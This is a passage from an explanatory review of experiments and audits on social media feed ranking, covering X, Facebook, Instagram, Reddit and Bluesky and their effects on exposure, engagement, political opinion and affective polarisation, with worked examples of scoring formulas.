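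In the first experiment, 141 people saw X's ordering of the posts in their feed beside an ordering by one value that mattered to them. They correctly identified the value-based ordering 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their own feed 73% of the time if they had changed one slider, and about 62% if they had changed more. The experiments show that people can notice the controls' effect on their feed. They didn't test whether people were happier with the new feed, kept using it or became less hostile to the other side.

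Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order had almost no relation to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. A random shuffle would also give a figure near zero, so this doesn't show that people disliked X's order. The direction of their choices is more informative. Their settings raised self-transcendence much more than self-enhancement, and openness to change more than conservation, whereas the 2024 audit had found that X demoted self-transcendence and amplified conservation.

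The two studies seem to disagree about what X promotes largely because they use different baselines. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in people's For You feeds, while Epstein and colleagues found the most amplification for tradition, rules and security. Suppose pleasure appears in 40% of posts from followed accounts and 35% of posts in the algorithmic feed, while tradition rises from 5% to 8%. Pleasure is still far more common than tradition in the feed, but the algorithm has reduced its share and amplified tradition by 60%.

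The 2024 audit's choice of baseline also limited it to posts from accounts people followed, so it didn't measure the values in posts X added from other accounts. A chronological baseline isn't neutral, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

### Why low-credibility posts spread

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) used a simulation to change one part of X's ranking system and observe the result, which audits can't do. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and fitted it to tweets about the 2024 US election, drawn from a collection of 40 million. They classified tweets by the websites they linked to, so the labels reflect the reliability of the source, not whether a particular claim was true.

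Their explanation concerns the weighted sum. Because it adds up all predicted actions, a large number of quick reactions can make up for a lack of replies. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for low-credibility tweets and 46% for high-credibility ones. Li and Gao regard likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. They propose a gate that holds a post back until the system predicts enough thoughtful engagement:

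gated score = ordinary score × 1 / (1 + e^(−(R − θ)/s))

R is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ (theta) is the threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate opens. The table uses X's 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, with θ = 0.1 and s = 0.02. The probabilities are invented, and the last two posts are the pleasant post and the insult from the earlier ranking example.

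| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Ordinary score | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour | 20% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.204 | 0.019 |
| News report | 8% | 1% | 1% | 0.185 | 0.158 |
| Pleasant post | 10% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.077 | 0.002 |
| Insult | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0.150 | 0.128 |

The gate ranks the news report above the rumour. In the simulations, rules of this kind reduced the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to high-credibility ones, and the threshold gate did so without reducing total engagement. Changing only the weights had little effect or made the problem worse.

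But the gate also greatly increases the insult's lead over the pleasant post, because it counts every reply as thoughtful. Epstein and colleagues found that replies were the form of engagement least in line with people's values. A gate that counted replies could therefore reduce misinformation while increasing quarrelling, unless the system could distinguish considered replies from angry ones.

The paper's title could also mislead, because low-credibility tweets in the real data received on average about a third as many views as high-credibility ones. Li and Gao argue that low-credibility tweets received more exposure than they would under a rule that required thoughtful engagement, which can be true even if they received less than mainstream news. The simulation also keeps its users fixed and doesn't retrain the ranking model, so it can't show how publishers of rumours would adapt to such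 a rule, for example by asking for replies.

### Whose preferences should count

A platform that learns from behaviour gets more data from heavy users than from light ones. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, while the heaviest users favoured algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

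YouGov classes 28% of social media users as heavy, meaning they spend at least two hours a day on social platforms. If heavy users averaged three hours a day and everyone else half an hour (invented figures), heavy users would account for 70% of all viewing time. A company could therefore see strong support for its algorithm in its usage data even if most of its users preferred something else.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which reported the poll in August, suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. People who already like algorithmic feeds may also use them more. Age probably explains part of the pattern, since heavy users tend to be younger. In a January 2025 YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while adults as a whole preferred chronological ones by 51% to 24%.

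Stated values are not always a good guide to what people want to read, either. Someone who cares about equality may want to hear about threats to it, and may think a bigoted post is worth replying to. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people set all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the personal values they had reported. A feed that chose posts by someone's general values would therefore also rely on a crude user model, though it would make different mistakes.

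Khambatta and colleagues found that people enjoyed recommendations based on their actual preferences more than those based on their ideal ones, but were less inclined to use the service again. On X, the posts people liked and reposted were fairly close to their stated values, so behaviour can be better evidence of what users want than a single engagement score suggests. A platform could bring its feed closer to those values, without asking users anything, by giving likes and reposts more weight relative to replies. It would still need another way to identify the replies that people were glad they wrote.

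## Experiments that switch a feed algorithm on or off

Researchers have randomly assigned people to algorithmic or chronological feeds to test whether the algorithm changes their politics as well as what they see. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, people who were switched to a chronological feed gave much the same political answers as people who kept the algorithm. The same was true on X in 2023. But X users who were switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved to the right politically.

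### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns both platforms, partnered with academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker on the 2020 experiments. According to UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over research decisions. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the academic whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

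Guess and colleagues recruited participants through an invitation at the top of their feeds. In the main experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group a chronological feed and left the others with the algorithm. The chronological group spent far less time on the platforms and liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of the time they saved on other apps that use algorithms. Iyer reports that the group's time on TikTok rose by 36%, or about 2.2 hours over the study, and its time on YouTube by 20%, or about 5.6 hours.

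Facebook's chronological feed contained about half as much uncivil content as its algorithmic feed, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from sources in between rose from about a quarter of the feed to a third.

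Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or turnout. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *Meta 2020 elections experiments*, puts the margin of error for affective polarisation at about ±0.03 SD. By the figures he cites, American affective polarisation rose by about 25 points, or 1.08 SD, between 1978 and 2020. On that scale, 0.03 SD is about 0.7 of a point, so the experiment could have detected quite a small effect.

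Two companion experiments on Facebook changed the feed in other ways.

| Change to the feed | What people saw | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Less uncivil content, more from untrustworthy sources | No detectable effect |
| No reshared posts | Less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources | No detectable effect |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Like-minded share cut from 53.7% to 36.2% | No detectable effect |

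Removing reshared posts did have one drawback, lowering people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 SD. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users that reduced posts from like-minded sources. On a typical day, the average participant with the altered feed saw 92 of these posts instead of 143, but was more likely than other users to react to the ones that remained. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero.

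### Meta's emergency measures

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had changed the algorithmic feed during the experiment. Around the election, the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, partly to slow false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and early March 2021.

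This matters most for the finding about untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less of it in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100. If the emergency measures had cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24%, the feed would have shown about 78 such posts without them. That would still be less than in the chronological feed, but the difference would shrink from 41% to 22%.

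That calculation is rough. The experiment began almost six weeks before the drop, so the measures can't have affected the whole experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users who had been reported repeatedly. On the other hand, a surge in election rumours may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

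*We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Some demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's systems, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, until Facebook switched it off on 30 November. Facebook withdrew others in early December, while the experiment was still running, and restored them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The algorithmic feed in the experiment was therefore a changing mixture of ordinary and emergency ranking.

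Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results. They replied that they had already described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested, and their paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the feeds people had at the time, but the experiment can't show how a chronological feed would compare with Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month. Bagchi and colleagues measured exposure rather than attitudes, so their criticism doesn't show that the effect on polarisation would have been different. Facebook has also changed its ranking since the experiment. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines the effects of several updates, including one in 2021 that explicitly reduced the visibility of political and civic news.

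### Turning X's algorithm on

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from some people who were already using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of giving it to people who weren't. The researchers didn't need X's help, because any user could choose a feed with or without the algorithm. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed both surveys.

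Before the experiment, 76% of these people used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. One turned the algorithm on for about half of the chronological users, and the other turned it off for about half of the algorithm users. The table shows where each group ended up.

| Outcome at the end | Chronological throughout | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm turned off |
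|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has no positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Follows a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.8% |

Turning the algorithm on moved the three opinions by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points (small differences from the table are due to rounding). The first figure is a change in an average score, because people could fully, partly or not at all share the Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which guards against picking out a few chance results. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations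 in the conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

Turning the algorithm off changed none of these opinions significantly. The index moved 0.02 SD in the conservative direction. About three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample can't explain this result. The published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected it if turning the algorithm off had undone a shift of 0.12 SD.

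Switching the algorithm on or off changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation by at most 0.005 SD. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, and that seven weeks may be too short to change those identities.

### Do followed accounts explain the asymmetry?

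Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to accounts that they then choose to follow. When someone switches to the chronological feed, posts from those accounts keep arriving, so the person's views don't move back. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results. One of them, Philine Widmer, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that they hadn't expected the effects to be so one-directional.

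The data on followed accounts fit the explanation but are limited. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. Turning the algorithm on raised the share following at least one conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, or about ten people in groups of this size. The increase in following political activists came entirely from conservative activists. The algorithm had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

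As a second test, the researchers used a browser extension to record the posts each person would see in either feed, whichever one they were using. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm contained 9 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This is close to what the explanation requires, because it describes what these people would see if they switched back. But only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and most of them had presumably started on the algorithm.

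New follows seem too rare to explain the whole asymmetry, since the share of people with no positive view of Zelensky rose by twice as many points as the share following at least one conservative account. Some people who already followed a conservative account may have followed more, which the table would not show. Others may have changed their minds because of what the algorithm showed them and then had no reason to change back, even if they followed no new accounts.

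The long-term algorithm users in the table had opinions close to those of people who had just switched to the algorithm, as one would expect if the shift happens within weeks and then lasts. But they were less likely to follow a conservative account (9.8% against 11.7%), whereas they should follow more of them if the algorithm keeps adding conservative accounts to people's follow lists. This is a weaker check, though, because the two groups are different kinds of people and the difference in follows is only about two points.

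Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left a platform, which also removes posts from the accounts they follow. Quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, whereas turning off the algorithm in 2020 didn't. Tom Cunningham disputes that reading of the 2018 experiment. Its polarisation index fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but the largest change was in answers to a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's view. The two measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly, so the contrast with the 2020 experiment is weaker than it seems.

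Nobody in the X experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again. The researchers also collected follow lists only at the end, so they could not tell when anyone followed an account. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release, therefore overstates the evidence when it reports that these effects persist after users return to the chronological feed. A direct test would turn the algorithm on for chronological users, then turn it off for half of them and remove the newly followed accounts from the follow lists of some of that half. If followed accounts sustain the shift, only the people who lost those accounts should move back.

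### The people who started on the chronological feed

The estimated effect of turning the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people who were not typical users. X opened on the algorithmic feed by default, so they had chosen to avoid it. They were slightly older, more likely to be white and more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%). They also used X more often, whereas YouGov found that the heaviest social media users favoured algorithmic feeds.

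Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other in these respects, and the asymmetry remained. But reweighting can't adjust for traits the survey didn't measure. For example, someone who wants control over their feed might react more strongly to unfamiliar posts than someone who has scrolled past such posts for years.

Because the algorithmic feed was the default, many users who had chosen the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before, so the experiment may have tested a return to it more than a first encounter. Any accounts they had followed during that earlier period should already have been in their chronological feeds. This makes it harder to interpret the result as the effect of first exposure, unless the algorithm had changed since they left it.

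About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and compliance was 89% among those who ran the browser extension. The main estimates group everyone by assigned feed, including people who ignored the instruction, which slightly dilutes any effect. About 22% of participants dropped out before the final survey, and the rate was somewhat higher among people who had to change feeds, but the results still held when the researchers tested how much this could affect them.

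The 5.5-point shift on the Trump investigations is equivalent to about one person in 18 giving a different answer. That is a substantial effect for a feed setting over seven weeks. Small changes could matter in a close election if they affected votes, but the experiment didn't measure votes. The true effect may well be smaller, because the confidence interval for the index extends down to 0.04 SD and experiments with modest samples tend to overestimate statistically significant effects.

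The result also comes from one platform in the summer of 2023, when the Trump investigations were in the news every week. X replaced its ranking system in January 2026. MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026) reports that in July X fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts people didn't follow. Turning on the current algorithm might have a larger, smaller or opposite effect.

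### What switching off can and cannot show

If exposure has lasting effects, turning an algorithm off measures only the part that wears off quickly:

measured change = accumulated effect × share of it that fades during the experiment

Suppose years on Facebook had widened the average user's thermometer gap by 0.3 SD, and 5% of that faded during the experiment. The measured change would be 0.015 SD, which the Meta experiments could not have distinguished from zero. The published results would look much the same if years on Facebook had done nothing. A null result from switching the algorithm off therefore rules out a large effect that fades quickly. It doesn't distinguish a large, lasting effect from no effect, so it is no better evidence of hidden harm than of safety.

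The X experiment makes lasting effects more plausible because there was a shift after the algorithm was turned on. It doesn't show that the same thing happened on Facebook, where none of these experiments turned the algorithm on for people who weren't using it. Switching feeds also changed content in different ways, since Facebook's chronological feed contained more political content than its algorithmic one, while X's contained less. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their intervention worked differently for people who had joined Facebook more recently. One might expect newer users to respond more if long exposure had fixed the opinions of long-time users, although by 2020 even newer users had some exposure.

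Germano et al. and Milli et al. point out that experiments on individuals also miss effects that depend on everyone's feed changing. For example, a person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared.

Tom Cunningham tried to estimate how much these omissions matter. The Meta experiments reduced individual users' exposure to political content by about 15%, for an average of about six weeks before they answered the survey. He guesses the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, after allowing for longer exposure, friends' feeds and the unusual period studied. If so, an undetected effect of 0.03 SD could correspond to 0.3 to 0.6 SD across the population. The experiments therefore leave open the possibility of a much larger effect, but Cunningham thinks other evidence makes social media an unlikely main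 cause of American polarisation.

Changing the feed for everyone could also have the opposite effect to changing it for one person. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. Engagement falls by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but it rises in about a third of the months. The model covers retweets, not opinions, so it can't show whether a platform-wide switch would make people less polarised.

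### Opinion, polarisation and intention

The X experiment found a shift in opinion but no change in affective polarisation, which leaves open whether the algorithm increased ideological polarisation. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, although Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare the groups reliably. If Democrats didn't move at all, an average shift of 0.12 SD would mean a shift of about 0.22 SD among everyone else. The two sides would then be further apart on these issues but dislike each other no more than before.

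The amount of new conservative content doesn't explain that pattern. Among political posts, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3% in Democrats' feeds and from 52.4% to 54.2% in the feeds of Republicans and independents. Democrats saw the larger increase, but their opinions moved less, probably because people are easier to persuade of what they are already inclined to believe.

The algorithm shifted the feed towards conservative posts without making it mostly conservative. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts were still almost twice as common in the algorithmic feeds of this sample, which had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The largest political change was the fall in posts by news organisations, from 26.7% to 11.3%, while posts by activists rose from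 21.5% to 27.3%.

The experiment didn't compare the reach of equally engaging conservative and liberal posts, so it can't show whether X's algorithm promoted conservative posts for their politics or their popularity. Nor does it show that X's owner wanted to move people to the right. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so an algorithm that selected posts only for popularity could have produced the same slant if conservative posts were drawing more engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), favours this explanation and regards the change in attitudes as a by-product of competing for attention. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's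 algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform.

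## Experiments that change what the algorithm shows

Switching an algorithm off changes many things about a feed at once. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, contained less incivility but more posts from untrustworthy sources, so their effects could have cancelled out. To find out which kinds of posts affect people, researchers need to change one kind and leave the rest unchanged. Until recently, they could do that only with a platform's help.

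### Reordering a feed from the browser

When someone opens X on a computer, the web page requests a batch of posts from X's servers and displays them in the order they arrive. A browser extension, which EurekAlert! compares to an ad blocker, can intercept the batch and send the text of the posts to the researchers' server. A program there scores each post, often with a language model, and the extension then shows the posts in a new order. This lets researchers run experiments without the platform's permission, on users who agree to install the extension.

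The extension can reorder only the posts that the platform has already picked, typically about 50 at a time, although researchers can insert posts they have collected elsewhere. It works in desktop browsers but not in phone apps. Scoring the posts takes a second or more, and a slow feed might itself drive people away, so researchers delay the control group's feed by the same amount.

### Ten days with more or less hostility

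In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X. An earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the set-up in detail. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

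The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who saw at least some politics in their For You feeds. They took part in the summer of 2024, around the time a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the presidential race. Everyone kept their ordinary feed for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added more of them to another's. Each of these groups had its own control group.

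| | Less hostility | More hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for warmth | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using X (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using X (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both confidence intervals for warmth almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as expected, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the final survey. That survey came the day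 after the experiment, so it can't show whether the change in warmth lasted.

Participants normally saw about 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile. The first treatment removed about 15 of the hostile posts and the second added only about four, yet the two changed warmth by similar amounts. One possible reason is that the added posts all matched the participant's own politics, so they probably attacked the other party. An ordinary feed also contains attacks on the participant's own side, and removing those might do less to improve the participant's view of the other party.

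None of the Meta experiments targeted hostility directly, so this result need not contradict them, although an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought it appeared to contradict an earlier study that had the platform's approval. The result is harder to reconcile with the 2023 experiment in which turning on X's own algorithm did not change affective polarisation. X's algorithm may have added too little hostility to have a visible effect, but an increase of only 23% was enough in this study. These participants may have been more responsive because it was election season or because they were chosen for having politics in their feeds.

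In the published version, people with the less hostile feed spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they reacted to a slightly larger share of what they saw, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. The 2024 draft had found no significant change in engagement, so X's loss of engagement was probably small.

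### Partisan recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Partisan content is often hostile, but a video can argue for one side of an issue without attacking anyone. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether one-sided recommendations change opinions in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. Participants chose what to watch from YouTube's actual recommendations, which the researchers had altered to be balanced for some people and slanted for others.

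In four experiments with almost 9,000 people and two political issues, the slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on policy attitudes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof now lies with people who say that algorithms polarise. That is reasonable for the claim that a few partisan recommendations radicalise ordinary viewers. But the experiments tested short-term exposure, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small group of vulnerable people.

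The experiments are also compatible with the results on X because Liu and colleagues measured positions on issues, whereas Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party. A week of reading insults can lower someone's opinion of people who disagree with them without changing their view of taxes.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Findings about one kind of content on one platform may not apply to other changes or other platforms. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for researchers to design better rankings, chose three entries and added two rankings of their own. They tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual order.

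Several of the rankings favour "bridging" posts, meaning posts that help people who disagree to understand each other or that appeal to both sides.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, respect and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.016 |
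| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defy expectations, such as a liberal sceptical of immigration | −0.020 | −0.064 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 | −0.068 |
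| All five pooled | | −0.027 | −0.038 |

The second ranking used a simple formula:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average of scores from automatic classifiers. "Persuasion" covers tactics such as fearmongering, stereotyping and scapegoating. With invented scores, a pleasant post might get 0.5 for bridging and 0 for the other terms, totaling 0.5. An insult might get 0.1 for bridging, 0.3 for persuasion and 0.9 for toxicity, totaling −0.5. The pleasant post ranks first, whereas X's 2023 weights put the insult first in the earlier example. The formula has no term for what the reader is likely to do. In practice, it moved posts by an average of about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

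Pooled across the five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The average gap between people's feeling thermometer ratings of the two parties, which was about 40 degrees, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Roughly half of the change in the polarisation index came from warmer feelings towards the other side and half from cooler feelings towards people's own side, although neither part was statistically significant by itself. Stray and colleagues calculate that a fall of this size would undo about two and a half years of growth in American affective polarisation.

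General trust in other people also rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankings had no significant pooled effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even for people whose feeds contained extra news.

People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts people didn't follow to their feeds. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team did too little testing with users, or that news about the other side is a bit depressing. The experience questions also asked whether people had seen anything "bad for the world", and a feed with more serious news could easily lead them to say yes.

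### How much weight the polarisation result can bear

The pooled effect on the polarisation index is significant at the 5% level, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to almost zero. The better-known figure of 1.5 degrees is less certain, because its interval runs from about −3.0 to +0.1. The team planned ten main outcomes in advance. If these were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 40%. The results on X have a similar direction, which makes a false positive less likely.

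Of roughly 17,000 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. Similar proportions dropped out of the treatment and control groups, so the comparison between them is probably fair. But the results describe people willing to keep a research tool in their browser, and the dropouts made the estimates less precise.

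The survey results cover less than six months of treatment. The rankings started between early September and late October, depending on the ranking and platform, and the last survey came in mid-January. The estimates combine that survey with one from the week before the November election, when some people had used their new Facebook ranking for only a week or two. So when the team describes the effects as permanent and potentially compounding, it is making a prediction. Nobody surveyed participants after the extension was removed or showed that the effect grew over time.

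The team had committed before the experiment to pooling the different rankings, which increases the sample. All five estimates point towards less polarisation, but only Add News and the ranking that demoted toxic posts had significant effects on their own. The experiment was too small to show that either worked better than the others. The pooled result is therefore better evidence on whether researchers with reasonable ideas can improve a feed at all than on which ranking a platform should use.

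The treatment was also diluted, because the extension didn't change the feeds on participants' phones, and they had to do only 30% or more of their social media use on a computer. If participants spent a third of their viewing time on a computer, and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, treating all their feeds would have an effect of about 0.08 SD instead of 0.027. Stray and colleagues expect still larger effects if a whole platform changed, partly because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. Some might adapt by making the same attacks in more respectful language, which would reduce the benefit.

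An effect of 0.027 SD is within the margin of error of the Meta experiments, so their null results don't conflict with this one. Together, the results suggest that the ranking changes outsiders have tested so far shift affective polarisation by at most a few hundredths of a standard deviation over a few months.

### What gentler ranking does to engagement

The Challenge recorded active time on each platform to test whether a feed that is better for society must be worse for business, as critics of platforms often assume. The figures below are changes in minutes per day.

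| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Reported effect for all five | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

These changes are larger than they look, because on the computer the average participant spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. The reported pooled effects amount to falls of about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and a rise of 11% on X.

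The pooled row may in effect describe only the two Uprank Bridging rankings. It matches the paper's separate estimate for those two almost exactly on every platform, which is unlikely to be a coincidence when the other three rankings gave different results. A simple average of the five separate estimates is −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. These have the same signs as the pooled figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

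Stafford objects in *Another algorithm is possible* that the paper's headline about not sacrificing engagement leaves out the fall on two of the three platforms. Across all three, the reported fall was 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level. The extension also could not detect whether people who spent less time on Facebook's website spent more on its phone app.

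The result for X is still surprising, because people spent more time there even though the ranking that demoted toxic posts didn't use X's predictions when it reordered each batch. One explanation is that X had already chosen 50 engaging posts out of thousands, so their exact order mattered less. Another is that X's ranking was not very good at holding attention. The Challenge team says it doesn't know why the platforms differed.

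In an earlier field experiment, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, later a member of the Challenge team, and colleagues hid toxic posts from social media users. Stray and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that toxic content draws more engagement. A platform that simply hid such posts would therefore probably lose some activity.

The Challenge tested nearly the same thing in a different way. Two of its rankings promoted bridging posts, and one of them also demoted toxic posts. On Facebook, the version that demoted toxic posts lost slightly more time than the other (0.37 minutes against 0.30). On X, it gained more (0.48 against 0.15). Demoting toxic posts therefore appeared to reduce time only slightly on Facebook and not at all on X. Moving posts down may have a different effect from hiding them, especially if something worth reading takes their place.

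Whether hostile posts increase engagement may also depend on which posts they are compared with. In the 2024 draft, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If so, a platform could replace hostile political posts with moderate ones and lose little engagement, but it would lose engagement if it replaced political posts with non-political ones.

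Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds without an extension. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) reports an eight-week experiment there. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how much other people disapproved of toxic posts. A feed designed to be more diverse reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform.

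### The bedtime reminder that kept people up

The experiments so far compare rankings as if each were a fixed rule, but a real recommender keeps learning from what people do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which this learning may have made a well-meant campaign backfire.

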